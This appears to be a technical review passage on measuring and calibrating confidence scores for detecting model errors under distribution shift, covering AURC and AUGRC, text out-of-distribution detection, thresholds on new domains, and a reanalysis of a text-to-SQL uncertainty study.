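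The CNN with the softmax score was 75.1% accurate on the 9,000 familiar CIFAR-100 images, so the new-class tests left out about 2,240 wrong answers. A score that accepted every familiar image and rejected every new one would be perfect in such a test, even though about a quarter of the answers it accepted would be wrong. Users therefore need a second result that includes these errors.

The number of new-class images also affects AURC, because each one counts as an error. For the same CNN and softmax score, AURC was much worse on house numbers (533) than on Tiny ImageNet (321), but the house-number test had 26,032 new-class images and the Tiny ImageNet test had 10,000. The failure AUROC, which does not depend on this number, was slightly better on house numbers (0.884 against 0.843). A tester who knows roughly how common new classes are in use should include them in the test set in that proportion.

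### Counting errors per answer or per input

Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC because it combines accuracy and ranking in one number. On familiar CIFAR-100 images, ConfidNet ranked its answers better than the softmax score averaged over dropout passes, with a failure AUROC of 0.889 against 0.875. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, at 75.5% against 73.3%. Dropout had the better (lower) AURC, 67.0 against 72.7, because its gain in accuracy outweighed its loss in ranking.

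Traub and colleagues, however, object that a few very confident errors dominate AURC. With ten predictions, a mistake in first place adds 0.293 to AURC, one in fifth place adds 0.085 and one in last place adds 0.010. A system can therefore have the better AURC even though it makes more errors and ranks them worse:

| | Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
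| System A | 1 and 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| System B | 4, 5 and 6 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

Traub and colleagues found a real case of this on CIFAR-10. The DeepGamblers score came with higher accuracy and better ranking than an entropy score from dropout, but its AURC was worse because a few of its 446 errors were made with very high confidence.

Their alternative, AUGRC, counts undetected errors among all inputs. It equals half the probability that, of two randomly picked predictions, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. For System A, these two cases have probabilities 0.04 and 0.16, so AUGRC is half their sum, 0.10. AUGRC improves whenever accuracy or failure AUROC improves and the other stays the same.

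However, System B's better AURC reflects a real advantage for some users. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) shows that AURC estimates the error rate a user should expect among accepted answers if coverage is picked at random. Someone who accepts only the three most confident answers gets no errors from System B and one from System A. AURC suits people who care about the reliability of each answer they receive, while AUGRC suits an operator who counts accepted errors among all incoming cases. If the intended coverage is known, the error rate at that coverage is more useful than either.

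The choice of metric does not overturn the main result of FD-Shifts. When Traub and colleagues rescored the CNN part of the benchmark with AUGRC, no method beat plain softmax in every test, and dropout improved softmax's score in most. They did not include the Mahalanobis distance. But when the underlying classifiers are equally accurate, AUGRC ranks two confidence scores in the same order as failure AUROC does, so the distance would still lose to softmax on the CIFAR-100 subtypes.

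*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) still uses AURC, with the highest class probability as the confidence score. The study computes the area from a coverage of 1/n, where n is the number of predictions, and warns that pooling the results of several test runs can give an AURC appreciably different from the average of the runs' separate values. Jaeger and colleagues found faults in earlier public code for AURC; one program, for example, ordered tied scores arbitrarily. AURC values from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

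### Background and semantic shift in text

For text, Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, explain why softmax confidence misses some shifts. They divide the features of a text into semantic features s, which depend on the label, and background features b, which do not. In a review, "best" is semantic and "movie" or "book" is background. If b is independent of the label, it drops out of the conditional:

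p(y|x) ∝ p(b|y) · p(s|y) · p(y) ∝ p(s|y) · p(y)

A classifier that has learned p(y|x) exactly will report the same confidence whatever the background. A language model's perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is, depends on both the background features and the features that determine the label.

Arora and colleagues compared the two scores on 14 pairs of datasets, using two models that are now old, RoBERTa as the classifier and GPT-2 for perplexity. The AUROC values below measure how well each score detects shifted texts, not errors.

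| Trained on → tested on | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, softmax | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics → other topics | 0.602 | 0.789 | – | No right answer available |
| Four Wikipedia categories → others | 0.754 | 0.888 | – | No right answer available |
| Film reviews (SST-2) → business reviews (Yelp) | 0.987 | 0.575 | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Yelp → SST-2 | 0.989 | 0.859 | 98.2% | 88.9% |
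| Inference between sentences: SNLI → RTE | 0.946 | 0.787 | 90.1% | 67.5% |
| Inference between sentences: MNLI → RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 | 84.8% | 76.5% |

Softmax was better on both tests with new classes, and perplexity was better on 11 of the 12 tests with a changed background. The third row shows that detecting a changed background can help little in detecting errors. Perplexity separates film reviews from business reviews almost perfectly, but the classifier is slightly more accurate on the business reviews. With equal numbers of each, flagging exactly the business reviews would give a failure AUROC of 0.49. The softmax score's 0.575 is poor for shift detection but appropriate for a good confidence score, since confidence should stay high when the answers stay right. On SNLI and RTE, where accuracy drops by more than 22 points, flagging exactly the shifted texts would give a failure AUROC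 of 0.67.

Both scores generally failed on eight further pairs that used challenge sets as test data. Classifiers gave wrong answers with high confidence when a text contained features that had only happened to go with a label in training. Language models gave high probability to strange texts that contained repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict. An input can therefore be shifted and answered wrongly without either score flagging it.

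Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, found that detecting text from a new source can be very easy. They measured how far each new text was from the familiar ones in the internal representation of RoBERTa, which had no training on the task. With newsgroup posts as the familiar data, the AUROC was 1.000 for six of seven other datasets and at least 0.988 for the seventh.

This method did worst when the new classes came from the same source as the familiar ones. With some categories of news article treated as familiar and the rest as new, the distance to the nearest familiar texts had an AUROC of 0.816 without fine-tuning and 0.925 after fine-tuning on the familiar categories. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.550 without fine-tuning and 0.877 with it. A nearest-neighbour threshold that accepted 95% of familiar articles also accepted 85% of the new ones without fine-tuning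 and 47% with it. Uppaal and colleagues explain that the pretrained model groups texts by source, and that fine-tuning splits each group by class.

A near-perfect score across sources may therefore show only that the sources look different. Uppaal and colleagues also separated two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, with an AUROC of 0.996 using the Mahalanobis distance. But in Arora and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on IMDB classified 89.2% of SST-2 reviews correctly. Rejecting every SST-2 review would lose about eight correct answers for each error avoided.

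*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) questions whether these methods even detect shift reliably. It argues that some methods measure uncertainty and others measure distance between internal representations, and that neither is the same as shift. An ambiguous picture of a familiar class can make a model uncertain, while a picture of a new class can look clearly like a known one. The paper reports that larger models, more data and combinations of the two approaches do not solve the problem, because the scores still measure uncertainty or distance instead of shift.

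### When a shift detector is the right tool

A shift detector is a sensible error detector when every available label is wrong, as with inputs from new classes. It is also the natural choice when there is no classifier, as when an engineer looks for unusual readings from a machine. It can also warn that a calibration result no longer applies, because a test on source data provides little evidence about inputs outside the source support.

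In other cases, the decision depends on the error rate among the flagged inputs. Suppose again that a human check costs 1 and a wrong answer costs 3. In the example of 100 inputs, letting the model answer everything costs 45. Using the perfect shift detector to pass all 50 shifted inputs to a human costs 65, of which 50 is for the checks and 15 is for the five errors on familiar inputs. Using the error detector costs 29, for 20 checks and three remaining errors.

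If all 50 shifted inputs belonged to new classes, the total would be 165 if the model answered everything and again 65 with the perfect shift detector. The two totals are equal when the model gets one third of the shifted inputs wrong, compared with 20% in the original example. An operator can estimate this error rate by having people label a random sample of the flagged inputs. If the rate is below one third, the operator should check on the labelled sample that a confidence score still ranks right answers above wrong ones and, if it does, use the score to choose some of the flagged inputs for the model to answer.

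## Which data may be used to calibrate a confidence score and set its threshold?

An operator who has people label a random sample of flagged inputs is using labels from the target. Many developers have no such labels when they calibrate a score or choose a threshold. They usually work under one of three conditions:

- They have labelled source data only, as when they release a model before anyone has used it.
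- They also have unlabelled target inputs, such as a month of scans from a new hospital that no doctor has read yet.
- They also have a labelled sample from the target, usually a small one.

Under covariate shift, source labels are useful even on their own. They show that the earlier model answers 90% of type A inputs and 70% of type B inputs correctly, so its accuracy on any mix of the two lies between 70% and 90%. Developers can find the mix from unlabelled target inputs and then use importance weighting to calculate the accuracy, which is 72% if nine tenths of the inputs are type B. With target labels, they can also check the assumption that p(y|x) hasn't changed. Under domain and compositional shift, developers without target labels have to assume more.

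| Shift | Source data only | With unlabelled target inputs | With a labelled target sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate, within the source support | A range of possible accuracies | Accuracy, calibration and a threshold, by weighting | A check that the conditional has not changed |
| Domain | The spread of results over held-out source domains | How unusual the inputs are; accuracy only under an assumption about the conditional | Accuracy, calibration and a threshold for this domain |
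| Compositional | Results for combinations withheld from training | How common each new combination is, if testers can recognise it | Results for the combinations in the sample, but not for others |

### Why unlabelled inputs cannot reveal accuracy

Suppose a model from one hospital is used at another, where 40% of scans are clear and 60% are borderline. It classifies 95% of the clear scans correctly and answers "disease" for every borderline one.

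1. Doctors at the new hospital diagnose disease in 80% of the borderline scans, as doctors at the old one did. Accuracy is 0.4 · 0.95 + 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.86.
2. They diagnose disease in only 20% of them. Accuracy is 0.4 · 0.95 + 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.50.

Both cases have the same scans, model answers, confidence scores, distances from the training data and rates of agreement with any other model. A method that uses only source data and unlabelled target scans therefore returns the same estimate, a, in both. The two errors, |a − 0.86| and |a − 0.50|, add up to at least 0.36, so the estimate is wrong by at least 18 percentage points in one of the cases, however many scans are collected.

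*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the data determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy if and only if the source distribution, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine p_te(y|x). Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

Unlabelled target data may not be enough to determine a model's accuracy, even when the shift is known to be either label shift or covariate shift. Suppose half of a spam filter's training messages are spam, and a certain phrase occurs in 45% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail. The filter marks a message as spam only if it contains the phrase, and is right 70% of the time. In the target, the share of messages with the phrase falls from 25% to 9%, which either kind of shift could explain. If it is label shift, spam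 now makes up 10% of the mail and the filter's accuracy has risen to 90%. If it is covariate shift, messages with the phrase are rarer but still spam nine times out of ten, and accuracy has fallen to 66%.

The same limit applies to choosing features. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which a developer must project the data onto either the horizontal or the vertical axis. The two domains differ only in how the target is labelled, so the developer can't determine which axis to use from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, however much of it there is.

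Some assumptions allow more than a pure covariate or label shift. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lets the labels and a few input features change together, and proves that performance can still be identified. With a small labelled target sample, no explicit assumption about the shift is needed, as *Quantification in-the-wild* (2015) notes for the related problem of estimating how common each class is. That paper considers only labelled samples drawn at random. Random sampling matters for error detection too, because labels for flagged answers alone give no information about the accepted ones.

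### What a fixed threshold does when the error rate changes

Let e be the model's error rate, t the share of errors that a detector flags, and f the share of right answers that it flags. Then

error rate among accepted answers = e(1 − t) / [e(1 − t) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

share of flags that are right = et / [et + (1 − e)f]

Suppose a detector flags 80% of errors and 20% of right answers, and the model is wrong 10% of the time. Of every 1,000 answers, the detector accepts 20 errors and 720 right answers, so 2.7% of the accepted answers are wrong. It flags 80 errors and 180 right answers, so 31% of the flagged answers are wrong.

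If the model's error rate rises to 40% while the detector keeps the same flag rates, the detector accepts 80 errors and 480 right answers, and flags 320 errors and 120 right answers. The error rate among accepted answers is now 14.3%, and 73% of the flags are right. The detector separates errors from right answers as well as before, so its failure AUROC is unchanged, but a user who relied on the earlier error rate of 2.7% gets more than five times as many errors per accepted answer.

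The flag rates can also change. In the third row below, the confidence scores rank answers as well as before but are all higher, so fewer answers fall below the old threshold. The flag rates in that row assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance. In the last row, the ranking is worse.

| | Model's error rate | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | All answers flagged | Error rate among accepted | Flags that are right |
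|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 10% | 80% | 20% | 26% | 2.7% | 31% |
| Target, same flag rates | 40% | 80% | 20% | 44% | 14.3% | 73% |
| Target, confidence too high | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% | 26% | 87% |
| Target, worse ranking | 40% | 35% | 20% | 26% | 35% | 54% |

An operator without target labels sees only the column for all answers flagged. If the flag rates for correct and wrong answers have stayed the same, that column is enough to calculate the error rate, e. The share flagged is 0.2 + 0.6e, so a share of 44% means an error rate of 40%. In the last row, the detector flags 26% of answers, as it did on the source. The operator would conclude that nothing had changed, although more than a third of the accepted answers are now wrong.

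Target labels would let the operator move the threshold. But with the original ranking, the same normal curves and the target's higher overall error rate, bringing errors among accepted answers back to 2.7% would mean accepting only about 17% of answers, compared with 74% on the source.

### Thresholds moved to new data

Jaeger and colleagues tested a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The algorithm that sets it accepts as many images as possible while keeping the probability that the error rate exceeds a chosen limit below δ. They set the limit at 15% for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 and fitted thresholds on validation images for several values of δ. On familiar test images, the error rate among accepted images stayed below the limit or very close to it. On corrupted images, the guarantees failed in order of their δ as the corruption grew.

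A smaller δ makes the threshold more cautious, leaving a margin that may absorb some shift. Jaeger and colleagues suggest developers could choose δ with an expected shift in mind. But δ describes only the chance of an unlucky validation sample, so δ = 0.01 does not mean a 1% chance of breaking the limit on corrupted images.

When a detector of AI-written text is applied to a new domain, its detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate can fall much more than its ability to rank machine text above human text. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a RoBERTa classifier on nine of the ten domains in MAGE, a collection of human and machine text, and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. The average AUROC, which measures how well the score separates machine text from human text, was 0.934, compared with 0.982 on MAGE's standard test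 set. The share of machine texts detected at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 0.801 to 0.588.

AUROC can even rank detectors in the wrong order for this use. Shen and colleagues tested detectors on academic texts from another benchmark, FAID. A detector trained on the MIRAGE benchmark had an AUROC of 0.920 but caught 4% of machine-generated texts at a 1% false alarm rate. One trained on peer reviews had a lower AUROC, 0.785, but caught 34% at the same rate.

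The detector's scores were far too high on human texts. In the ten MAGE tests, 60.4% of the 5,000 human texts received a machine probability of at least 0.95. Nearly all the confident errors were human texts, and the detector missed very few machine texts. The detection rate at 1% false alarms depends only on the order of the scores, as AUROC does, so it exposes a weakness in the ranking but can't show whether the scores are too high. Shen and colleagues nevertheless argue that testing at a low false-alarm rate exposes this overconfidence. Setting a threshold that gives exactly 1% false alarms in a new domain also requires human texts from that domain. With at most 500 human texts per domain, about five of them determine the threshold. A developer who has only source data must reuse a threshold from the source domain, and any threshold up to 0.95 would have flagged at least 60% of the human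 texts in these tests.

Labelled target texts helped, but by very different amounts. Adapting a detector with ten texts per class from the new domain raised the average detection rate from 0.588 to 0.625, and combining the adapted and original detectors raised it to 0.690. On another benchmark, results hardly changed when the number of texts per class varied from 5 to 50, so Shen and colleagues attribute the gain mostly to the training that prepared the detector for adaptation. A detector trained on FAID classified essays that were new to it as human, machine or mixed with 72.7% accuracy, which rose to 91.5% after further training on the essays' validation set.

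*Grounding Probes* reports how a detector performs when the error rate falls. The detector estimates the probability that a source text does not support an answer. On RAGTruth, where 34.9% of answers contain hallucinations, its best version has an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the share of hallucinations caught and the share of flags that are right) of 0.763 at a threshold of 0.5. For answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, about 10% of which contain hallucinations, F1 is about 0.40.

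Much of this drop could come from the hallucination rate alone. A detector that always flags 80% of hallucinations and 20% of good answers would have an F1 of 0.74 when 34.9% of answers are hallucinations and about 0.44 when 10% are. The ranking is also somewhat weaker on these two models, with AUROCs of 0.811 and 0.824, against 0.842 to 0.916 on the other four.

The training method probably adds to the problem, because it gives the two classes equal total weight, as if half of all answers contained hallucinations. If the real rate is 10% and nothing else differs, a score of 0.5 from such a detector corresponds to a hallucination probability of about 10%. The paper advises anyone with a different hallucination rate to set their own threshold.

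The default threshold was even further off on HaluEval, though the paper gives only AUROC figures there. Transfer to HaluEval's question answering was good, but AUROC fell to 0.68–0.80 for dialogue and 0.64–0.70 for summaries. RAGTruth also contains summaries, so sharing a task was not enough to ensure transfer.

### Calibration from agreement between answers

A developer can also get calibration data without labels by asking a language model the same question twice. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, record a 1 if the two answers agree and a 0 if they don't. A single result is very noisy, but the average over many questions with similar confidence scores estimates how often the model repeats its answer at that confidence. They fit a rising step function from score to agreement rate and report its value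 as the new confidence. After calibration, the model needs to answer each question only once.

The score can be the language model's average token probability or the output of a small model that Zollo and colleagues train to predict agreement from the language model's activations. The table gives the ECE for the small model's output, averaged over up to nine reasoning models, two sets of mathematics problems and three sets of factual questions.

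| Data used for calibration | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (token probabilities) | 0.102 | 0.293 |
| Unlabelled questions from a different dataset | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Unlabelled questions from the test dataset | 0.046 | 0.119 |
| Labelled questions from the test dataset | 0.038 | 0.064 |

Calibrating on unlabelled questions from the target dataset achieved about 88% of the reduction in ECE that labels gave on mathematics, and 76% on factual questions. On factual questions, however, ECE was still nearly twice as high as with labels. The table doesn't include labelled questions from a different dataset, so it doesn't show whether they would work better than unlabelled questions from the target dataset.

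The version based on token probabilities had the lower average ECE when the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset (0.069 against 0.083). It had a higher ECE than the other version after every change of language, mathematics set or factual question set. On mathematics its ECE reached 0.140, worse than with no calibration. A developer who compared the two versions only on questions from the calibration dataset would have picked the one that was less robust to shift.

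Zollo and colleagues prove that, with enough questions from the target distribution, the reported confidence approaches the average agreement rate for answers given that confidence. This guarantee covers agreement rather than correctness. With C for the reported confidence, S for the agreement rate and Z for correctness (1 or 0),

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

The theorem makes the first term on the right small, but the method does not control the second. If a model gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, the agreement rate is 0.9 and the accuracy of that answer is zero. Agreement depends only on the questions and the model, so it would be the same in both hospital cases. The guarantee also requires the calibration and test questions to come from the same distribution, as Zollo and colleagues point out.

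### Estimating accuracy without target labels

Other researchers have tried to estimate the accuracy itself. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) compared several methods for doing this on image classifiers in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, picks the threshold at which the share of source answers below it equals the source error rate. It estimates target accuracy as the share of target answers above that threshold. In the list of ten predictions used to illustrate the metrics, three are wrong, so the threshold falls between 0.60 and 0.65. If half of the target answers are above it, the estimate is 50%. Difference of confidences (DoC) estimates target accuracy as the source accuracy minus the drop in mean confidence between source and target. Confidence optimal transport (COT)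 measures how far the predicted probabilities on the target lie from the distribution of source labels.

These estimates tend to be too high under natural shifts, because networks are often overconfident on inputs far from their training data. Roschewitz and Glocker therefore added a distance check to ATC. The check counts an answer as wrong if the image's internal representation lies farther from its 25 nearest training images than 99% of validation images do. The table shows the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

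| Shift | DoC | COT | ATC | ATC with distance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → corrupted images | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet → a newly collected test set | 4.9 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Tissue images → another hospital | 7.6 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Living things → new subtypes | 21.1 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 14.5 |
| Photographs → paintings, cartoons, sketches | 55.4 | 12.6 | 46.0 | 26.2 |
| Handwritten digits → house numbers | 61.4 | 15.2 | 49.5 | 16.0 |

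The accuracy estimates were good for mild shifts but poor for larger ones, where users would need them most. The distance check counts every unfamiliar image as an error, so its estimates are too low unless the classifier gets nearly all such images wrong. Roschewitz and Glocker acknowledge this and argue that underestimating accuracy is safer than overestimating it, because a low estimate prompts an audit.

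The distance check also improved a method that estimates accuracy from how often two networks with different random starts give the same answer. On house numbers, the average error of its estimates fell from 34.6 to 15.6 points.

A more modest goal is to find out which domains a model will do worst on. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, trained or prompted classifiers with data from one domain. A second model learned from examples of the classifiers' right and wrong answers, predicted their errors in the other domains, and ranked the domains by the number of predicted errors. The researchers tested this on tweets from 15 American cities, which the classifiers labeled as offensive or not, and on Amazon reviews from 15 product categories.

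| Error predictor | Rank correlation with true accuracy, cities | Rank correlation with true accuracy, product categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.635 | −0.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.625 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.527 | −0.086 |
| RoBERTa | 0.419 | −0.057 |
| Linear model | 0.126 | 0.346 |

Rammouz and colleagues attribute the difference to how much accuracy varied. Its standard deviation was 2.8 points across cities but only 1.5 points across product categories, so small errors in the estimates could reorder the categories. When they widened the gaps artificially, the correlations rose from about 0.2 to 0.8. With 3,000 reviews per category and 70% accuracy, sampling error alone gives measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so even the "true" ranking of the categories is uncertain.

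The size of the gaps does not explain why the best predictor for cities was useless for product categories. A developer without target labels would not have known which predictor to trust. Even a correct ranking would not be enough to set a threshold, because the error rate among accepted answers depends on each domain's accuracy, not its rank.

### What a test report has to state

Developers can end up using target labels through any choice they make by looking at results. In *Grounding Probes*, for example, the researchers averaged their detector's score with another detector's, using a weight of 0.45 that they chose on the test data. Compared with equal weights, this raised AUROC by only 0.0004, but it raised F1 at the fixed threshold by 0.016. Choosing a setting on test data can therefore make a threshold look better than it is, even if it barely changes the ranking. Shen and colleagues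 adapted their detector with 20 labelled texts per domain, but they also chose their combination rule because it gave the best results of those they tried.

A report should therefore name the data behind each choice, including the calibrator, the threshold, the layer, any mixing weight and the choice among methods. For each of these it should state

- whether the data came from the source or the target, and whether they had labels
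- how many items and how many domains or combinations they covered, and how the testers sampled them
- whether any of the same items, or others from the same domain, appear in the final test
- what the testers assumed about p(y|x), if they relied on unlabelled target inputs.

Calibrators fitted on labelled shifted data, as in some of Somov and Tutubalina's SQL experiments, belong under the third condition of access. Their results don't show how a calibrator would perform without those labels.

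Testers should report the model's error rate on both the source and the target. They should also report the share of target answers flagged at the source threshold and the error rate among those accepted. If they have target labels, they should reset the threshold on part of the labelled sample and report the same figures for the rest. A large improvement after the reset means the old threshold was in the wrong place, while a small one suggests that the score ranks answers poorly or that the target is much harder.

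Checking a threshold can take few labels. If an operator labels 59 randomly chosen accepted answers that were not used to set the threshold and finds no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted answers is below 5%.

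## What did one study of database queries find under all three shifts?

Most experiments on model uncertainty test one kind of shift. In a 2025 study, Somov and Tutubalina tested the same error detectors on new databases, new query structures and unanswerable questions, so their results allow a rough comparison of the three.

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning questions into database queries. Testers usually score a query by execution match, which means running it and comparing its result with that of a reference query. A wrong query often runs and returns a plausible result, so someone who can't read SQL needs some other warning that the query may be wrong.

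### The test sets, the score and the rejection rules

Somov and Tutubalina used four test sets: three splits of PAUQ, the corrected version of SPIDER, and EHRSQL.

- New databases: no database appears in both training and testing.
- New templates: a template split with the same databases on both sides. Placeholders replace table and column names as well as values, so two queries that differ only in their columns count as the same template.
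- Longer queries: a length split in which every test token occurs at least once in training.
- Unanswerable questions: EHRSQL's own test set, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions.

The study used PAUQ partly because only 231 of its queries return nothing, compared with 1,665 in SPIDER. If a reference query returns nothing, a wrong query that also returns nothing would be counted as correct.

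The fine-tuned models were two sizes of T5, an older language model, and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Llama 3 was fine-tuned in two ways, once by adjusting all its weights and once with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Each GPT-4 prompt included five examples. All these models are now well behind the best available.

At each step, a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The entropy of this spread is

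H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

Entropy at a step is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and 0.69 when two tokens each have half. The uncertainty score for a whole query is the highest entropy at any step, on the view that a query is only as reliable as its least certain token. One even choice between two columns therefore gives the query a score of at least 0.69, however certain the other tokens are. Somov and Tutubalina couldn't get GPT-4's full distributions, so for that model they averaged the tokens' log-probabilities, which can hide a single uncertain choice.

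They tried three rules for rejecting queries:

- a threshold on the score
- logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an error from the score and rejects the query if it exceeds 0.5
- a Gaussian mixture, which treats the scores as a blend of two normal distributions, one for right queries and one for wrong ones, and rejects a query if its score more probably comes from the second.

With the score u as its only input, logistic regression rejects a query when θ₀ + θ₁u > 0. This is also a threshold on u, so the first two rules can differ only in the threshold's value. Averaged over all models and test sets, the mixture caught 80% of errors and the other two rules each caught 87%. Somov and Tutubalina still preferred the mixture because it kept more of the correct queries.

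### Results for T5-3B

The table shows the results of the mixture for T5-3B, the larger T5 model, which had the best calibration.

| | New databases | New templates | Longer queries | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before rejection | 70.9% | 73.8% | 28.2% | 71.2% |
| Share of errors caught | 81.6% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 91.9% |
| "False discovery rate" | 44.4% | 33.5% | 17.0% | 8.6% |
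| Accuracy minus false discovery rate | 26.5% | 40.4% | 11.2% | 62.6% |

Somov and Tutubalina conclude that the detectors catch most errors under domain and compositional shift but reject too many correct queries, and that they work much better on EHRSQL. That broad conclusion is sound, but the third row needs closer examination.

The paper defines the false discovery rate as one minus precision, which is the share of rejected queries that were correct. It then subtracts this rate from accuracy, which is a share of all requests, and describes the result as "1-2 correct generations per 5 requests". The subtraction would make sense only if both figures were shares of all requests.

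Three of the 60 combinations of rule, model and test set support reading the false discovery rate as a share of all requests. In each, Llama 3 is tested on new templates, the rule accepts some wrong queries, and the false discovery rate equals the accuracy to three decimals. If the rate is a share of all requests, the two match when the rule rejects every right query. If the rate were one minus precision, the rule would have to reject right and wrong queries at the same rate. Running the public code could settle the question.

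On this reading, dividing the third row by the first gives the share of right queries that T5-3B loses. The figures below are this report's own calculations from Somov and Tutubalina's published results. The last two rows use the earlier penalties of 1 for a human check and 3 for a wrong answer.

| | New databases | New templates | Longer queries | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right queries lost | 63% | 45% | 60% | 12% |
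| Rejected queries that were wrong | 35% | 32% | 78% | 75% |
| Error rate among accepted queries | 17% | 20% | 49% | 4% |
| Failure AUROC of the accept-or-reject decision | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Cost per 100 requests with the detector | 84 | 80 | 110 | 42 |
| Cost per 100 requests if the model answers all | 87 | 79 | 215 | 86 |

Each of the three PAUQ shifts is the worst on a different measure. The detector loses the most right queries on new databases, is worst at telling right from wrong on new templates, and accepts the most errors among its accepted answers on longer queries. Longer queries look mildest in the published column, at 17%, but T5-3B gets only 28% of those queries right, and the detector rejects three fifths of them.

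At these costs, the detector is clearly worth using only on EHRSQL. It saves very little on new databases and makes things slightly worse on new templates. On longer queries, using it costs more than having a human check everything, which would cost 100.

If the column is one minus precision, the losses are 27%, 11%, 44% and 3%, and longer queries are the worst case. The order is also uncertain because results varied between training runs. Somov and Tutubalina trained each fine-tuned model three times, and the last row of their results for T5-3B had a standard deviation of 16 points on new databases and 23 on new templates. Another three runs could easily reverse the order of those two.

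The choice of rejection rule matters as much as the shift. Logistic regression rejects 37% of T5-3B's correct queries on new databases, 97% on new templates, all of them on longer queries and 2% on EHRSQL. The 97% is odd because ordinary logistic regression gives error probabilities that average to the true error rate in the data used for fitting, which should be about 26% here. The rule rejected about 95% of all the queries, and if each of those had an error probability above 0.5, the average would be above 47%. The fit must have given errors extra weight or used a sample with far more errors than the test data.

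GPT-4 was the most accurate model on all three PAUQ test sets, at 77%, 86% and 66%, but the mixture rejected 75%, 98% and 96% of GPT-4's correct queries. GPT-4 had a different uncertainty score from T5, so this comparison doesn't show that its probabilities were less informative than T5's.

### Calibration

Somov and Tutubalina compared three ways of turning the score into a probability. The simplest rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. Platt calibration fits a logistic curve, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never changes direction. The table gives the Brier scores, averaged over the four test sets. The last column, again calculated for this report, shows the Brier score of a model whose confidence always equals its accuracy on each test set.

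| Model | Stretched | Platt | Isotonic | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 0.200 | 0.121 | 0.117 | 0.211 |
| T5-3B | 0.170 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.202 |
| Llama 3, LoRA | 0.220 | 0.216 | 0.199 | 0.215 |
| Llama 3, all weights | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.175 | 0.217 |
| GPT-4 | 0.239 | 0.160 | 0.152 | 0.193 |

Isotonic regression was best for every model. The constant column helps to rule out the possibility that T5 led simply because its test results were easier to predict on average. After calibration, T5's scores are about half the constant's, while those of Llama 3 with LoRA are barely better than the constant's.

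Even after isotonic regression, the models were well calibrated only on EHRSQL. Somov and Tutubalina attribute the poor calibration on the PAUQ test sets to shift. But they fitted the calibrators on a random part of each test set and evaluated them on the rest, so there was no shift between the two parts. With enough examples, isotonic regression should have come close to calibration on all four test sets. A small or unstable fitting sample therefore probably explains part of the poor calibration.

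### Unanswerable questions and complex queries

On EHRSQL, the mixture was more likely to catch a query written for an unanswerable question than a wrong query for an answerable one. With T5-3B's scores, it caught both kinds well.

A later study, *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger gap on the same benchmark. The average token entropy of GPT-4o mini had an AUROC of 0.947 for detecting unanswerable questions but only 0.565 for detecting wrong answers. However, a simple classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.955 for unanswerable questions. These questions were easy to recognise by their form because, in the study's training data, they came from about 16 short templates and had a median length of 17 characters.

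This affects how to read the good results on EHRSQL. According to Song and colleagues, 20–33% of the questions in the benchmark's own evaluation sets are unanswerable. T5-3B was wrong on 28.8% of its EHRSQL test questions. If at least 20% of the test questions were unanswerable and the model got them all wrong, they made up more than two thirds of its errors. The 92% of errors caught would then mostly measure the detection of questions with an unusual form.

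Somov and Tutubalina also expected the detector to assign wrong queries a higher probability of error when they were long or used many tables and columns. They plotted these probabilities for T5's wrong queries and found no visible relation to query length or to the number of tables and columns.

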